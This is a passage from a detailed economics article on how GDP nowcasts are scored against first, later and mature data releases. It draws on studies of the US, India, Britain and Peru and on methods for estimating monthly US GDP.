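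These accuracy figures don't measure how GDPNow performs against later estimates. The Atlanta Fed publishes its past nowcasts in a spreadsheet, so anyone can rescore them, and recent revisions allow a rough estimate of the result. BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026), a page that collects its recent GDP announcements, gives 1.4% as the first estimate for the fourth quarter of 2025 and 0.7% as the second. Together with the three quarters of 2026, this makes four revisions between first and second estimates, of −0.7, −0.4, 0.0 and +0.9. Their root mean square is 0.60. If that is typical, and if the revisions are unrelated to GDPNow's errors, the model's RMSE against second estimates would be √(1.17² + 0.60²), or about 1.32. Four quarters are too few to give a reliable figure, but a rise of about that size would not make GDPNow a bad model. The Atlanta Fed says the evidence that GDPNow is more accurate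 than professional forecasters is not compelling, a judgement based on first estimates.

### Choosing among the later figures

An evaluator who rejects the first estimate has to choose among several later ones. Croushore ties the choice to the evaluator's beliefs about revisions. If each revision brings the figure closer to the truth, the latest vintage is best. If a benchmark revision in effect replaces the variable with a different one, the right figure is the last one published under the old definitions. If early releases follow a pattern of their own, an evaluator can reasonably compare forecasts with early releases alone. Researchers have acted on all three beliefs, often without checking whether another choice would have changed their results. Among the studies Croushore lists, some use the first release, some the third, some the first annual update and some the last figure before a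 benchmark revision, so their accuracy figures are not comparable.

Liebermann (2010), in *Real-Time Nowcasting of GDP*, chose the second estimate because it is less noisy than the first but still close to what forecasters predict and what decision makers use at the time. BEA publishes it within two months of the quarter's end. By then BEA has source data for all three months, but it still extrapolates trends for almost as many components as in the first estimate.

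The third estimate uses better data than the second, and the two used to differ little. Clements and Galvão (2017), in *Predicting Early Data Revisions to US GDP*, found that between 2001 and 2013 the change from first to second estimate ranged from −2.5 to +1.5 points, while the change from second to third stayed within 0.6 points either way. In 2026, the third estimate differed from the second by 0.5 points for the first quarter and 0.7 points for the second quarter. The second-quarter change coincided with BEA's annual update, which now appears on the same day as that quarter's third estimate but usually came out in July during the years they studied. A third estimate for a second quarter may therefore reflect new methods and seasonal factors that third estimates for other quarters lack. The update did not cause the first-quarter change, so small third revisions may have been a feature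 of the earlier period.

The first annual update draws on fuller data but comes sooner after some quarters than others. The September 2026 update covered data through the first quarter, which had ended six months before. The second quarter will first be included in the September 2027 update, about fifteen months after it ended. An evaluator who scores every nowcast against the first annual update therefore mixes figures whose ages differ by up to nine months.

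Choosing a fixed age only partly avoids this. Six months after a first quarter ends, its figure has just been revised in the annual update, while at the same age the figure for any other quarter is normally still the third estimate. Waiting longer, such as three years, gives every quarter about three annual updates and captures much more revision. In the 18-country study described earlier, growth figures had moved more than twice as far after three years as after five months. But BEA makes a benchmark revision roughly every five years, so about 60% of quarters will go through one within three years, and some nowcasts will be scored against definitions introduced after the nowcasts were made. The wait also reduces the number of observations. In December 2026, the most recent quarter with a three-year-old figure is the third quarter of 2023, so a model introduced in 2024 could not yet be scored.

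Using the last figure before a benchmark revision avoids scoring forecasts against new definitions that forecasters could hardly have used, since BEA usually doesn't publish past values under a new method until the day of the revision. But the figures again differ in age. When BEA redefined output in July 2013, the latest figure for the first quarter of that year was a third estimate about a month old, whereas figures for quarters several years earlier had been through repeated annual updates. An evaluator also has to wait up to five years for the next benchmark revision before the series is complete.

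The latest vintage requires no waiting, and Liebermann considers it the closest to true growth. But it mixes old figures with new ones and includes benchmark revisions that no forecaster could have anticipated. Anyone who repeats the calculation a year later with the vintage that is then the latest will also get different errors for the same nowcasts, even for quarters long past.

An evaluator can reduce this problem by naming the vintage of GDP data used and reporting results for two or three vintages. If the nowcasts rank the same against all of them, it doesn't much matter which vintage is best.

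### When the ranking holds and when it changes

A well-known test of this kind is Stark (2010), *Realistic Evaluation of Real-Time Forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, which measures the accuracy of the survey's forecasts up to the second quarter 2010 survey. The Philadelphia Fed runs the survey every quarter, asking economists to forecast GDP and other series. Stark scored the forecasts against several versions of the historical figures from the Philadelphia Fed's archive of vintages. He compared them with simple baseline models, including a no-change rule and an autoregressive model, which predicts growth from its own past values. He estimated the baseline models in real time so that they had no advantage from revised data. The Philadelphia Fed's *Forecast Error Statistics for the Survey of Professional Forecasters* continues this work with files of forecasts, outcomes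 and errors for the survey and the baseline models.

Liebermann reports that, for GDP growth, the survey's accuracy worsened when it was scored against later revisions of the data, but its performance relative to the baseline models changed little.

The proxy-error formula predicts this when revisions are unrelated to the forecasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the survey has an MSE of 3 against the first release and the baseline model an MSE of 5. If later revisions have a variance of 1 and neither forecaster could have foreseen them, the two MSEs rise to 4 and 6. The survey's MSE is a third higher, but its lead over the baseline is still 2, and the ratio of the two RMSEs moves only from 0.77 to 0.82. Revisions therefore have a large effect on the survey's own measured error but little effect on its comparison with the baseline.

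Liebermann's own test is closer to how central banks now nowcast. It covers October 2000 to June 2010 and uses a dynamic factor model, the type behind the New York Fed's nowcast. Such a model assumes that a few hidden common factors drive most of the variation in a large set of monthly series. Liebermann collected the vintages of 59 series so that the model used exactly the data a forecaster could have seen on any given day. The model estimates the factors with a Kalman filter and smoother, giving zero weight to unpublished figures, and then predicts GDP growth by regressing it on the factors.

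The nowcasts became more accurate against the second estimate as data arrived, though not at every step. The model compared well with the professional forecasters at the survey's deadline and was more accurate than them afterwards, because it kept updating and the survey's answers did not. The results were very similar against the third estimate, but this is a weak check of robustness because the second and third estimates had a correlation of 0.9 in Liebermann's sample. The evidence that the survey added nothing to the model also has a weakness, because it holds for the best specification. She picked that specification after seeing which one had the smallest errors, which a forecaster in 2005 could not have done.

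The choice of vintage did matter in other comparisons. Robertson and Tallman (1998), in *Data Vintages and Measuring Forecast Model Performance*, forecast several measures of real output using the composite index of leading indicators, which combines monthly series that tend to turn before the economy does. They found that the choice of vintage could change both the size of the differences between models and the qualitative conclusion, at least over short horizons. With real-time data, a model that included the index predicted industrial production no better than one that used only past industrial production.

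The two studies' results differ partly because of their inputs. The index's compilers chose its components after seeing which series would have predicted past recessions, so any test that uses a revised index benefits from hindsight. If a study changes the vintage of both the inputs and the benchmark at once, this effect can't be separated from the effect of the benchmark choice. Stark changed only the figures used to score the forecasts, which were already on record as survey answers. The contrast between the two studies is therefore weaker evidence about benchmarks than it looks. Robertson and Tallman also cautioned that more research was needed before extending their result to other series, such as the money supply.

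The size of the gap between the forecasts probably matters too. Professional forecasters know a lot about the current quarter that a no-change rule ignores, so their lead is large and revisions seldom reverse it. Two good models may differ by much less, so a revision can more easily change which one ranks higher.

Clements and Galvão (2017) tested whether forecasters can predict the revisions. They took the median forecasts from surveys that the website Econoday collected on the Friday before each GDP announcement from 2001 to 2013, and compared them with a no-change rule, which predicts that the second estimate will equal the first and the third will equal the second. For second estimates, the survey's RMSE was half that of the no-change rule, and its advantage was greater in recessions. For third estimates, the survey was no better than the no-change rule. Models that used monthly indicators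 and daily share returns predicted the third estimate better, so the forecasters had not used all the available information.

This is consistent with the finding that GDP revisions are largely news, because the forecasters had an extra month of data. A revision can be unpredictable on the day of the first estimate and fairly predictable four weeks later, after new trade and inventory figures have come out. GDPNow's last nowcast comes before the first estimate, when those figures aren't yet available, so missing a revision of this kind is not a flaw in the nowcast.

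### Predicting the final figure from the first

Waiting for a later figure delays evaluation of the most recent nowcasts, which are usually the ones people want to judge. In *Evaluating real-time forecasts in real-time*, Van Dijk, Franses and Ravazzolo propose using the first release to predict the final value and scoring current forecasts against that prediction.

The method begins with quarters that are old enough to have both a first release and a final value. A regression links the two:

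final valueₜ = αₜ + βₜ × first releaseₜ + εₜ,

where εₜ is the part of the final value that the first release does not explain. If revisions are pure news, α is 0 and β is 1, so the best prediction of the final value is the first release itself. If the first release contains noise, β is less than 1. A positive α means that the agency tends to revise growth up.

The subscript t on α and β allows them to change over time. Van Dijk and co-authors include structural breaks, or occasional jumps in the coefficients, because a benchmark revision can alter the relationship between first and final figures. If BEA widens its definition of output and growth rises in most past quarters, old first releases will look too low by an amount that doesn't help predict the next revision. With breaks, the regression can estimate separate coefficients for the new regime instead of averaging across both, as it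 would with fixed coefficients.

The evaluator then applies the latest coefficients to recent first releases. If, for illustration, α is 0.5 and β is 0.9, the first release of 3.4% for the third quarter of 2026 gives a predicted final value of 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.4 = 3.56%. GDPNow's 3.3% would then be 0.26 points too low. A rival nowcast of 3.8% would be 0.24 points too high, making it slightly more accurate than GDPNow, although its error against the first release would be 0.4 points compared with GDPNow's 0.1.

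The predicted value is uncertain, both because revisions vary and because the coefficients are only estimates. Van Dijk and co-authors use Bayesian estimation, which produces a range of plausible values for the coefficients instead of a single one, and hence a range of plausible final figures. Under squared error this uncertainty has a simple effect. If the final value y has a predicted mean ŷ and a variance V, the expected squared error of a forecast f is

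E[(y − f)²] = (ŷ − f)² + V.

V is the same for every forecast of that quarter, so it raises all the expected errors equally without changing the forecasts' ranking against ŷ. But scoring against ŷ alone would leave out V and so understate every forecaster's expected error.

Van Dijk and co-authors applied the method to US GDP growth, comparing the Survey of Professional Forecasters with the Greenbook, the forecasts that Federal Reserve staff prepare for its policy meetings. They started from the premise that a forecast's accuracy may depend crucially on which data evaluators compare it with.

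The method must be fitted to final values, and after a benchmark revision it takes years for quarters under the new definitions to acquire them. The coefficients are therefore least reliable just when a break has made the old ones obsolete. The prediction also depends only on the first release, so scoring against it can't reward a nowcaster for knowing something that BEA had not yet counted. In the example above, the predicted final value of 3.56% is well short of the 4.3% that BEA published four weeks later. Because US GDP revisions are largely news, the regression may often return something very close to the first release, in which case the evaluator gains little beyond a realistic estimate of V.

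## GDP in India, Britain and Peru: the same nowcasts scored against early and late figures

Indian GDP figures change much more after publication than American ones. The standard deviation of revisions to India's growth rate is about 60% of the standard deviation of final growth, whereas Aruoba (2008) put the same ratio at 28% for the United States. *Nowcasting Indian GDP* (Bragoli and Fosten, 2018) found that its model beat simple baselines when scored against final figures but lost most of its advantage when scored against first releases.

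### India: a lead that disappears

When Bragoli and Fosten did their study, India's Central Statistical Office published quarterly GDP almost two months after the quarter ended, and no public database kept the original figures. They rebuilt them from the office's press notices, which went back only to May 2009. Their test covers the 32 quarters from 2007 to 2014, so only the last 24 have true first releases. For the first eight, they used figures that the office may already have revised. Their final figures come from a later vintage, which includes the new base year and methods that India adopted in early 2015. All growth rates are measured from the same quarter a year earlier, because the office did not seasonally adjust its figures.

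They tested three dynamic factor models of increasing size. The small model uses nine Indian series on output, trade and business opinion. The medium model adds ten financial and price series, such as share prices and the rupee's exchange rate. The large model adds five foreign series, including US industrial production, to represent demand for India's service exports, on which timely data are lacking. One baseline was an autoregression that predicts growth from the previous quarter's growth. Another averaged the predictions of 23 bridge equations, each using a single monthly indicator.

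The table shows the autoregression's MSE minus the factor model's, in squared percentage points, so a positive number means the factor model was more accurate. Bragoli and Fosten report gaps relative to the large model for final figures and to the medium model for first releases. The other gaps follow by subtraction.

| Date of nowcast | Medium model, final figures | Medium model, first releases | Large model, final figures | Large model, first releases |
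|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 of the quarter | 2.00 | 0.09 | 2.41 | −0.87 |
| Month 2 | 2.68 | 0.56 | 3.21 | −0.45 |
| Month 3 | 0.83 | −0.08 | 1.47 | −0.42 |
| First month after the quarter | 1.10 | 0.01 | 1.75 | −0.35 |
| Second month after the quarter | 1.12 | 0.13 | 1.81 | −0.26 |

The large model was more accurate than the autoregression in every row against final figures, but less accurate in every row against first releases. The medium model's lead over the autoregression almost disappeared against first releases, but the model was still more accurate than the average of the bridge equations in every row, significantly so at the 5% level in three of the five.

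The two sets of nowcasts probably differ, because Bragoli and Fosten appear to have changed the GDP series that the models learn from as well as the one used for scoring. Some of the swing may therefore have occurred even with an unchanged benchmark, because the models learned less from first releases.

### Why the Indian ranking changed

Bragoli and Fosten attribute the result to the size of India's revisions and conclude that available economic data predict the first release less well than the final one. Large revisions alone do not explain a change in ranking, though, because under the proxy-error formula the benchmark's errors must also be correlated with the difference between the nowcasts.

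The autoregression could have benefited from such a correlation, because Indian revisions tend to go in the same direction as the one before. Over 39 quarters, they ranged from −3.8 to +4.4 percentage points, and the coefficient linking each revision to the previous one was 0.545. An autoregression that uses first releases carries last quarter's error into its next prediction, where it partly matches the new error in the benchmark.

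For a rough estimate of this effect, suppose the autoregression multiplies last quarter's growth by 0.8 and the errors are unrelated to growth. Indian revisions have a variance of 2.12, so scoring against first releases adds 2.12 to the MSE of a nowcast unrelated to the errors, but only 2.12 × (1 + 0.8² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.545) = 1.63 to the autoregression's. The autoregression therefore gains about 0.5, much less than the 3.66 by which the large model's lead in the second month of the quarter fell.

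Most of the swing must have another cause, and I guess that the factor models anticipated some of the revisions. The early figures greatly overstated growth during the financial crisis of 2008–9. Share prices and foreign industrial output were falling then, and a model that used them could have produced nowcasts closer to the final figures than to the first ones.

The news and noise tests fit this explanation loosely. Bragoli and Fosten rejected pure noise (p = 0.03). They could not reject news at first (p = 0.58), but did once they added the previous quarter's revision to the regression.

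Revised inputs could also have made the factor models look more accurate than they would have been in real time. Bragoli and Fosten found no archive of vintages for the monthly indicators, so the models used figures that nobody had at the time, and revised industrial production probably agrees better with revised GDP than with the first GDP release. But the small model, which relies most on such series, did worse against final figures than the two larger models. Much of the data the larger models added, such as share prices and exchange rates, is hardly ever revised.

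With only 32 quarters, a few large errors can determine the result. If the autoregression misses by five points in one quarter and the factor model by one, the gap between their mean squared errors grows by (25 − 1)/32 = 0.75, so four such quarters would account for nearly all of the large model's biggest lead. The crisis quarters are the most likely to contain such errors, and several of them come from before May 2009, when the "first releases" were not true first releases.

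The statistical evidence is also weaker than the change of sign suggests. Against final figures, the large model's lead over the autoregression was significant at the 10% level in three of the five rows. Bragoli and Fosten did not test whether the lead changed significantly between benchmarks. In the second month of the quarter, the better factor model led by 3.21 (standard error 1.65) against final figures and by 0.56 (standard error 0.84) against first releases. If the two estimates were independent, the difference of 2.65 would have a standard error of about 1.85. The ratio of the two is 1.4, well below the conventional threshold of 2. This is only a rough guide, because the estimates cover the same quarters and so are not independent. The Indian study is good evidence that the choice of benchmark can determine a published conclusion. It gives only weak support for the claim that factor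 models predict mature Indian figures better than an autoregression does.

### Britain: a model that can aim at any release

In the first version of *Uncertain Kingdom*, Anesti, Galvão and Miranda-Agrippino (2018) argue that forecasters have to choose which estimate to aim at, and that the right choice depends on the consequences of their errors, so traders may prefer the first release and central banks a mature figure. Some British models are built to forecast one of these estimates. Lopresto, for example, co-wrote a paper on a system that forecasts the components of GDP and combines them into a range for the first release.

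Anesti and colleagues built a model that can aim at several releases. When they tested it, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) published its first estimate of a quarter's GDP after about four weeks, a second after eight and a third after thirteen. The estimates rested on 44%, 80% and 90% respectively of the data needed to measure output. An ordinary factor model contains one GDP series, but theirs, the release-augmented dynamic factor model, treats the first four estimates as four related series. For a given quarter,

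release k = λₖF + εₖ,

where F is the state of the economy as estimated from all the data, λₖ is the sensitivity of release k to it, and εₖ is the part that F does not explain. (The actual model has three factors and spreads them over several months.) Subtracting one release from the next gives the revision:

(λₖ₊₁ − λₖ)F + (εₖ₊₁ − εₖ).

The first term allows for news. If λ₁ is 0.8, λ₂ is 0.9 and F is 1, the expected revision is 0.1 upward. If new survey data then raise F to 1.5, the expected revision rises to 0.15. The second term captures the removal of measurement errors. The model does not assume that any release is the truth. Its target is the first release until the ONS publishes it, then the second, and so on.

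Anesti and colleagues ran a real-time test of the new model on 41 quarters, from late 2006 to late 2016, with more than 1,500 vintages. They compared it with an ordinary factor model that used the full GDP vintages, which combine mature figures for older quarters with early figures for recent ones. Against the first release, the new model's RMSE was 23% lower at the start of the quarter and 7% lower on the day before publication. The gain probably comes from using other first releases to predict first releases.

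The model's RMSE shortly before each release was 0.40 percentage points of quarterly growth for the first release, 0.09 for the second, 0.12 for the third and 0.03 for the fourth. British quarterly growth is not annualised. The error falls sharply after the first release because the ONS usually changes its early figures very little. The table compares the model with a rule that repeats the previous official figure and with Bloomberg's survey of economists.

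| Release forecast | Release-augmented model | Previous official figure | Bloomberg survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.093 | 0.077 | 0.055 |
| Third | 0.119 | 0.108 | 0.088 |

For both releases, the model was slightly less accurate than repeating the previous figure, though neither difference was significant at the 5% level. The economists were more accurate than both, but their advantage over repeating the previous figure was significant only for the second release, and only at the 10% level. Production and employment data, which arrive late in Britain, helped the model update its forecast of the first revision, as did business surveys. New data after the second release added almost nothing.

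Early British releases are so similar that choosing among them makes little difference to a nowcast's score. From 1990 to 2016, the standard deviation of the first revision was 0.09 points, compared with 0.53 for growth itself. Using mature figures makes more difference. Anesti and colleagues used the May 2018 vintage to score the nowcasts they had made just before each first release. The model's 95% intervals should have missed about two of the 41 quarters, but they missed five of the first releases and only three of the 2018 figures.

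They then regressed the 2018 figures on the first release and the model's nowcast. The first release received a weight of 0.66 and the nowcast, made a day earlier, a weight of 0.45. So the nowcast contained information about the 2018 figures that the ONS's first release did not, and a benchmark of first releases would count that information as error. The nowcast's weight fell to 0.40 beside the second release and 0.28 beside the third, where it was no longer significant. Even the 0.45 is imprecise, with a t-statistic of 2.03. The 2018 figures for late 2016 had also been revised for little more than a year.

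Britain's apparent recession in 2012 shows the same effect in a single quarter. In April 2012, the ONS reported that output had fallen by 0.2% in the first quarter, after a fall of 0.3% in the quarter before. According to Warwick Business School's *Is there a better way of calculating a country's GDP?*, the Bank of England reportedly planned to restart its asset purchases. The ONS revised the recession away in June 2013, and by May 2018 its figures showed growth in both quarters. The model's nowcasts for early 2012 had stayed positive until the first release came out, while professional forecasters had predicted a fall. Scoring against the 2018 figure instead of the April 2012 one therefore changes which of them had the right sign, from the forecasters to the model.

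Over the whole sample, the professionals were more accurate than the model against first releases. The model came close only after Anesti and colleagues left out five quarters from 2008 and 2012 in which human judgement had mattered most, which favours the model because it did badly in those quarters. Its RMSE was then 0.33, compared with 0.30 for the Bank of England and 0.26 for the National Institute of Economic and Social Research. Against the 2018 vintage, everyone's errors grew, but the model did better relative to the professionals, as one would expect if the professionals were trying to predict the number the ONS would announce.

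### Peru: early figures that are predictably too low

Peru's statistics institute publishes GDP every month, about two months after the month ends, and then revises the figure roughly once a month. Many users treat the preliminary figures as final, and the institute keeps no archive of old estimates. Cruz, Winkelried and Torres (2026), in *Nowcasting GDP using data revisions in an emerging economy*, recovered the old estimates from the central bank's weekly reports, which reprint the figures. Reports from before 2013 existed only on paper, so they scanned them and corrected the text-recognition errors by hand, such as a 9.4 read as 5.4.

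Their data run from 2001 to 2024 and leave out 2013, when the base year changed, and the pandemic years 2020 and 2021. They treat the twelfth release, published about thirteen months after the month it measures, as final. Growth is again year over year. The table shows how far the first five releases fell short of the final figure on average, and the RMSE that remained after a correction.

| Release | Average shortfall (percentage points) | RMSE after correction, as % of the original |
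|---|---|---|
| First | 0.286 | 85.8 |
| Second | 0.257 | 86.4 |
| Third | 0.172 | 84.6 |
| Fourth | 0.117 | 93.6 |
| Fifth | 0.076 | 96.4 |

All five shortfalls are significant at the 1% level. The shortfall is also larger when growth is stronger. For first releases, the regression predicts a shortfall of 0.131 + 0.036 × the published growth rate, or about 0.31 points when the institute reports 5%.

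Cruz and colleagues trace much of the pattern to the way the institute fits its monthly figures to quarterly totals, which are based on fuller surveys. About two thirds of any revision at the third release tended to be undone at the fourth. To test whether the quarterly totals were responsible, they separated months whose release coincided with a quarterly figure from the rest in the regression. For months without a quarterly figure, the coefficient measuring the reversal shrank from −0.69 to −0.05. Upward revisions were larger when a quarterly figure came out.

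Their correction predicts the gap between a release and the final figure from the release itself, its latest revision and the previous month's revision at the same stage. Last month's gap would also help, but it isn't known until about a year later, so they estimate it from earlier releases and revisions, giving older months less weight. For first releases, which have no revisions yet, each month contributes 0.080 + 0.024 × its growth rate, and 36.5% of the estimated gap carries over to the next month. If growth has been reported at a steady 5%, each month contributes 0.200 and the estimated gap settles at 0.200/(1 − 0.365) = 0.315 percentage points. A first release of 5.0% therefore becomes a nowcast of about 5.3%.

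The correction cut the RMSE by about 14 or 15% for the first three releases, and these gains were statistically significant. There was little left to predict after the third release. Cruz and colleagues appear to have measured the gains on the same 239 months they used to estimate the correction, so the improvement in real use would probably be smaller.

### Scoring against first releases when revisions are predictable

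A benchmark made of Peru's first releases favours nowcasts that are too low. Suppose one nowcast is right on average about final growth, another is 0.286 points lower on average, and their errors are otherwise equally large. Against final figures, the low nowcast's MSE is higher by 0.286², or 0.082. First releases are also 0.286 points too low on average, so against them the low nowcast is unbiased and the accurate nowcast's MSE is higher by 0.082. More data would make this wrong ranking look more certain. The corrected figures that Cruz and colleagues produce would also score worse than the uncorrected first releases, which match this benchmark perfectly.

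Scoring against the fifth release, which comes about six months after the month in question, would rank the two nowcasts correctly. The remaining shortfall of 0.076 would add 0.006 to the accurate nowcast's MSE and 0.044 to the other's through bias. An evaluator who can't wait could score against corrected first releases instead. About 86% of the RMSE remains after the correction, but the ranking is still correct on average if nowcasters cannot predict the remaining error. In Britain, the release-augmented model apparently could predict part of it.

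An evaluator can use predictable revisions to correct early figures only if the predictor is available in time. The Peruvian correction needs only published releases. In India, the previous quarter's total revision predicted a quarter's revision, but it depends on final figures that came years later. An evaluator can learn from old data that India's early errors persist, but cannot use last quarter's error to correct this quarter's first release.

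## Monthly US GDP: building a series the government does not publish

Britain and Peru publish GDP every month, but the United States publishes it only by quarter. An evaluator can add up three monthly nowcasts and compare the total with BEA's quarterly figure, but this tests only the total. Suppose output was 100 in every month of the first quarter. One nowcast is 99, 100 and 101 for April, May and June, and another is 101, 100 and 99. Both add up to 300, so both match a published growth rate of zero. Yet output grows by about 1% a month in the first nowcast and shrinks by about 1% a month in the second.

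The next quarter's figure doesn't show which nowcast was right. A total of 303 would fit the first if output was 101 in June and stayed there, and the second if output rose from 99 in June to 101 in July and stayed there.

A formula links quarterly growth to five monthly growth rates. Let g₁, g₂ and g₃ be growth in the three months of a quarter, and let g₋₁ and g₀ be growth in the last two months of the quarter before. Quarterly growth is approximately

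Q = ⅓g₃ + ⅔g₂ + g₁ + ⅔g₀ + ⅓g₋₁.

The formula's weights come from comparing April with January, May with February, and June with March, then averaging the three comparisons. April's growth contributes to all three comparisons, March's and May's to two each, and February's and June's to one each. In the first nowcast above, growth is −1% in April and about +1% in May and June, so Q = −1 + ⅔ + ⅓ = 0. The second nowcast reverses all the signs, so Q is again 0. Each quarter adds one published number but three unknown monthly growth rates, so countless monthly paths fit the same history of quarterly GDP.

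### Splitting a quarter with the help of monthly data

Many monthly paths add up to the same quarterly total, and temporal disaggregation uses related monthly series to choose one. The crudest method multiplies a monthly indicator by a constant within each quarter so that it adds up to the quarterly total. If the total is 300 and the indicator reads 48, 50 and 52, the multiplier is 2 and the monthly estimates are 96, 100 and 104. But the multiplier changes from quarter to quarter. If it rises from 2 to 2.06 in July, estimated output gets an extra 3% jump that isn't in the indicator. A method that Denton published in 1971 avoids such jumps by changing the multiplier gradually from month to month. In the same year, Chow and Lin proposed regressing the quarterly series on the indicators' quarterly values, applying the estimated coefficients to the monthly indicators, and spreading the residuals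 over the months.

All these methods assume that an indicator moves with output from month to month the same way it does from quarter to quarter. This assumption cannot be tested with quarterly data.

The Kalman smoother can use many indicators at once, including ones that start in different years, and calculate how uncertain each monthly value is. Barrett (2025), in *Estimated Monthly National Accounts for the United States*, used it to build monthly GDP from January 1950 to March 2025. He split GDP into eight components and kept the list of monthly series short because extra indicators can make the estimates less accurate. In the table, "fit" is the share of an indicator's unexpected monthly movement that the model attributes to the component.

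| Component | Monthly data | Starts | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods consumption | BEA's own monthly figures | 1959 | exact |
| Services consumption | BEA's own monthly figures | 1959 | exact |
| Business investment | Non-residential construction spending | 2002 | 0.26 |
| Housing investment | Two series on housing starts | 1960 and 1959 | 0.08 and 0.02 |
| Government spending | None | | |
| Exports | Census Bureau export volumes | 1992 | 0.62 |
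| Imports | Census Bureau import volumes | 1992 | 0.01 |
| Inventories | Change in all inventories | 1997 | 0.90 |
| | Change in manufacturers' inventories | 1950 | 0.12 |

Barrett first fits a smooth long-run trend to each component of GDP and works with the percentage gaps from that trend. He assumes that each month's gap is a fixed fraction of the previous month's gap plus a surprise. The fraction is between 0.96 and 0.985 for every component except inventories, where it is 0.81.

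The second step models the surprise in an indicator as a multiple of the surprise in its component plus noise. Surprises in different components can also be correlated. People who buy new houses also buy refrigerators, for example, so an unexpectedly strong month for goods consumption raises the estimate of housing investment. When monthly consumption data begin in 1959, uncertainty about imports falls by almost half, although no new import data start that year.

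In the third step Barrett estimates the fractions, multiples and correlations. He cannot observe the monthly components, but their behaviour determines how their observed quarterly averages should vary. If θ₀ is the variance of a component's monthly gap and θ₁ and θ₂ are the covariances between gaps one and two months apart, the quarterly average has a variance of about (3θ₀ + 4θ₁ + 2θ₂)/9. Barrett chooses parameters that match such quantities to the quarterly data. However, different monthly patterns can produce the same quarterly variances, and he concedes that the method cannot identify some short-lived movements within a quarter. For consumption he could check the result against monthly data. The estimated fraction for goods was 0.978 from quarterly figures and 0.969 from monthly ones, and for services it was 0.979 and 0.973.

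Finally, he runs the smoother, treating the published quarterly totals and monthly consumption as exact, so the monthly estimates add up almost perfectly to BEA's quarterly figures. GDP is the sum of the components.

### How precise the monthly series is

Barrett's standard error for the level of monthly GDP averages 0.56% in the 1950s and 0.30% in the 1960s. It is below 0.3% in every later decade, falling to 0.15% in the 2000s and 2010s before rising to 0.18% in the 2020s. The estimates are this precise mainly because he knows consumption exactly, and consumption makes up roughly 70% of spending-side GDP. Adding more indicators, such as federal outlays and industrial production, narrowed the standard error by no more than about 0.01 percentage points. Each extra series adds information but also another relationship to estimate, and the two effects roughly cancel.

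Nowcasters usually care about growth, which is harder to estimate than the level. The errors for the three months of a quarter must add up to zero because the monthly estimates match the quarterly total. This makes the errors negatively correlated, with a correlation of about −0.5 if the three months are equally uncertain. The standard error of growth from one month to the next is then √3 times that of the level, or about 0.26% in the 2010s. An economy growing 2.4% a year grows about 0.2% a month, so the series cannot reliably show whether output rose or fell in an ordinary month, though it is much more informative in a month like March 2020.

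Barrett rates the series more favourably. He divides the typical month-to-month variation in GDP by its standard error and gets about eight for the 2000s and 2010s. But he appears to use the model's figure for the variation, which is 1.30% of trend for the 2010s, while his estimates for that decade had a standard deviation of only 0.72% around the trend. The ratio therefore probably overstates how informative the series is in a calm decade.

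### Hiding a series that does exist

These standard errors come from the same model as the estimates, so they are accurate only if the model is correct. Barrett couldn't check them against true monthly GDP, so he tested the method on goods consumption, for which BEA does publish monthly figures. He removed those figures, re-estimated all the parameters, and had the model infer monthly goods consumption the way it infers investment or exports. In one version he gave it monthly data on durable goods consumption, in another real retail sales, and in a third no monthly data on goods.

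He then checked where each published figure fell in the distribution the model predicted for it. If the stated uncertainty is right, a tenth of the figures should fall in the lowest tenth of their distributions, half in the lower half, and so on. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest departure from this pattern. A low p-value means that the stated confidence intervals are probably wrong.

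| Period | Model given durable goods | Model given retail sales | Model given neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 0.078 | 0.000 | 0.036 |
| 1970s | 0.334 | 0.062 | 0.104 |
| 1980s | 0.444 | 0.016 | 0.110 |
| 1990s | 0.971 | 0.016 | 0.095 |
| 2000s | 0.215 | 0.004 | 0.040 |
| 2010s | 0.857 | 0.982 | 0.955 |
| All six decades | 0.145 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Barrett's introduction describes the intervals as "almost exactly correct", but the table supports this only for the version with durable goods. Over the whole period, the test clearly rejects the other two. The version with durable goods also had an advantage, because durable goods are part of goods consumption and its data therefore included part of the hidden series exactly. The model has no exactly observed part for housing investment, and it has no monthly indicator for government spending, as in the last column's version.

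The rejections may make the problem look worse than it is. With 720 months of data, even a small departure from the expected pattern can produce a very low p-value, and in Barrett's charts both the durable goods and the retail sales versions lie close to the ideal line. The test also assumes independent observations, but errors within a quarter are not independent. But when Barrett left out uncertainty about the model's parameters and kept only the smoother's uncertainty, the intervals were clearly much too narrow.

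The check shows how well calibrated the model's uncertainty about one component is, but not how well the monthly series would rank nowcasts, because a well-calibrated model can still have errors that favour one nowcast over another.

### Testing a method where monthly GDP exists

Another way to test a method is to apply it to a country with official monthly GDP. Jung (2025) did this for Britain in *Machine Learning-Based Estimation of Monthly GDP*. Jung trained four models to predict quarterly growth from quarterly values of indicators such as industrial production, unemployment and share prices. Two were neural networks, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) and an LSTM, which is designed to retain information from earlier observations. The others were XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and Elastic Net, a linear regression that shrinks weak coefficients towards zero. Jung then gave each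 model the monthly values of the indicators and scaled the results so that each quarter's three monthly growth rates added up to its published growth.

Jung compared the results with the official monthly index, which starts in 1997 and equals 100 in October 2022. The errors below are in index points. The last column shows how often the estimate and the official series agreed on whether output was growing, after Jung converted both to quarterly rates with the five-month formula.

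| Model | Mean absolute error | RMSE | Correlation | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 1.21 | 2.66 | 0.972 | 93% |
| LSTM | 1.18 | 3.34 | 0.954 | 91% |
| XGBoost | 1.32 | 5.73 | 0.873 | 91% |
| Elastic Net | 49.37 | 779.26 | 0.056 | 81% |

The highest correlations are limited evidence of accuracy, because both series rise over time and any two series that do so are highly correlated. The agreement on direction is also limited evidence, because the scaling had already given the estimates the correct growth for every quarter, and British output grows in most quarters anyway. An average error of 1.2 points is large beside the monthly changes a nowcaster is trying to detect, usually a few tenths of a point. But the errors are in levels, so a mistake in one month can persist for years.

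The scaling itself causes two problems. First, it forces the monthly growth rates within a quarter to add up to quarterly growth, when they actually add up to growth from the last month of the previous quarter to the last month of this one. In the example that opened this section, monthly growth of −1%, +1% and +1% adds up to about +1%, although quarterly growth is zero, so Jung's rule would exclude the true path. Second, the rule divides by the sum of the preliminary monthly estimates, which can be close to zero. If a model's preliminary rates are 0.1%, −0.3% and 0.3%, they add up to 0.1%, and matching a published growth rate of 0.6% multiplies each by six, to 0.6%, −1.8% and 1.8%. This may well explain Elastic Net's very large errors, which Jung attributes to extreme outliers in certain periods.

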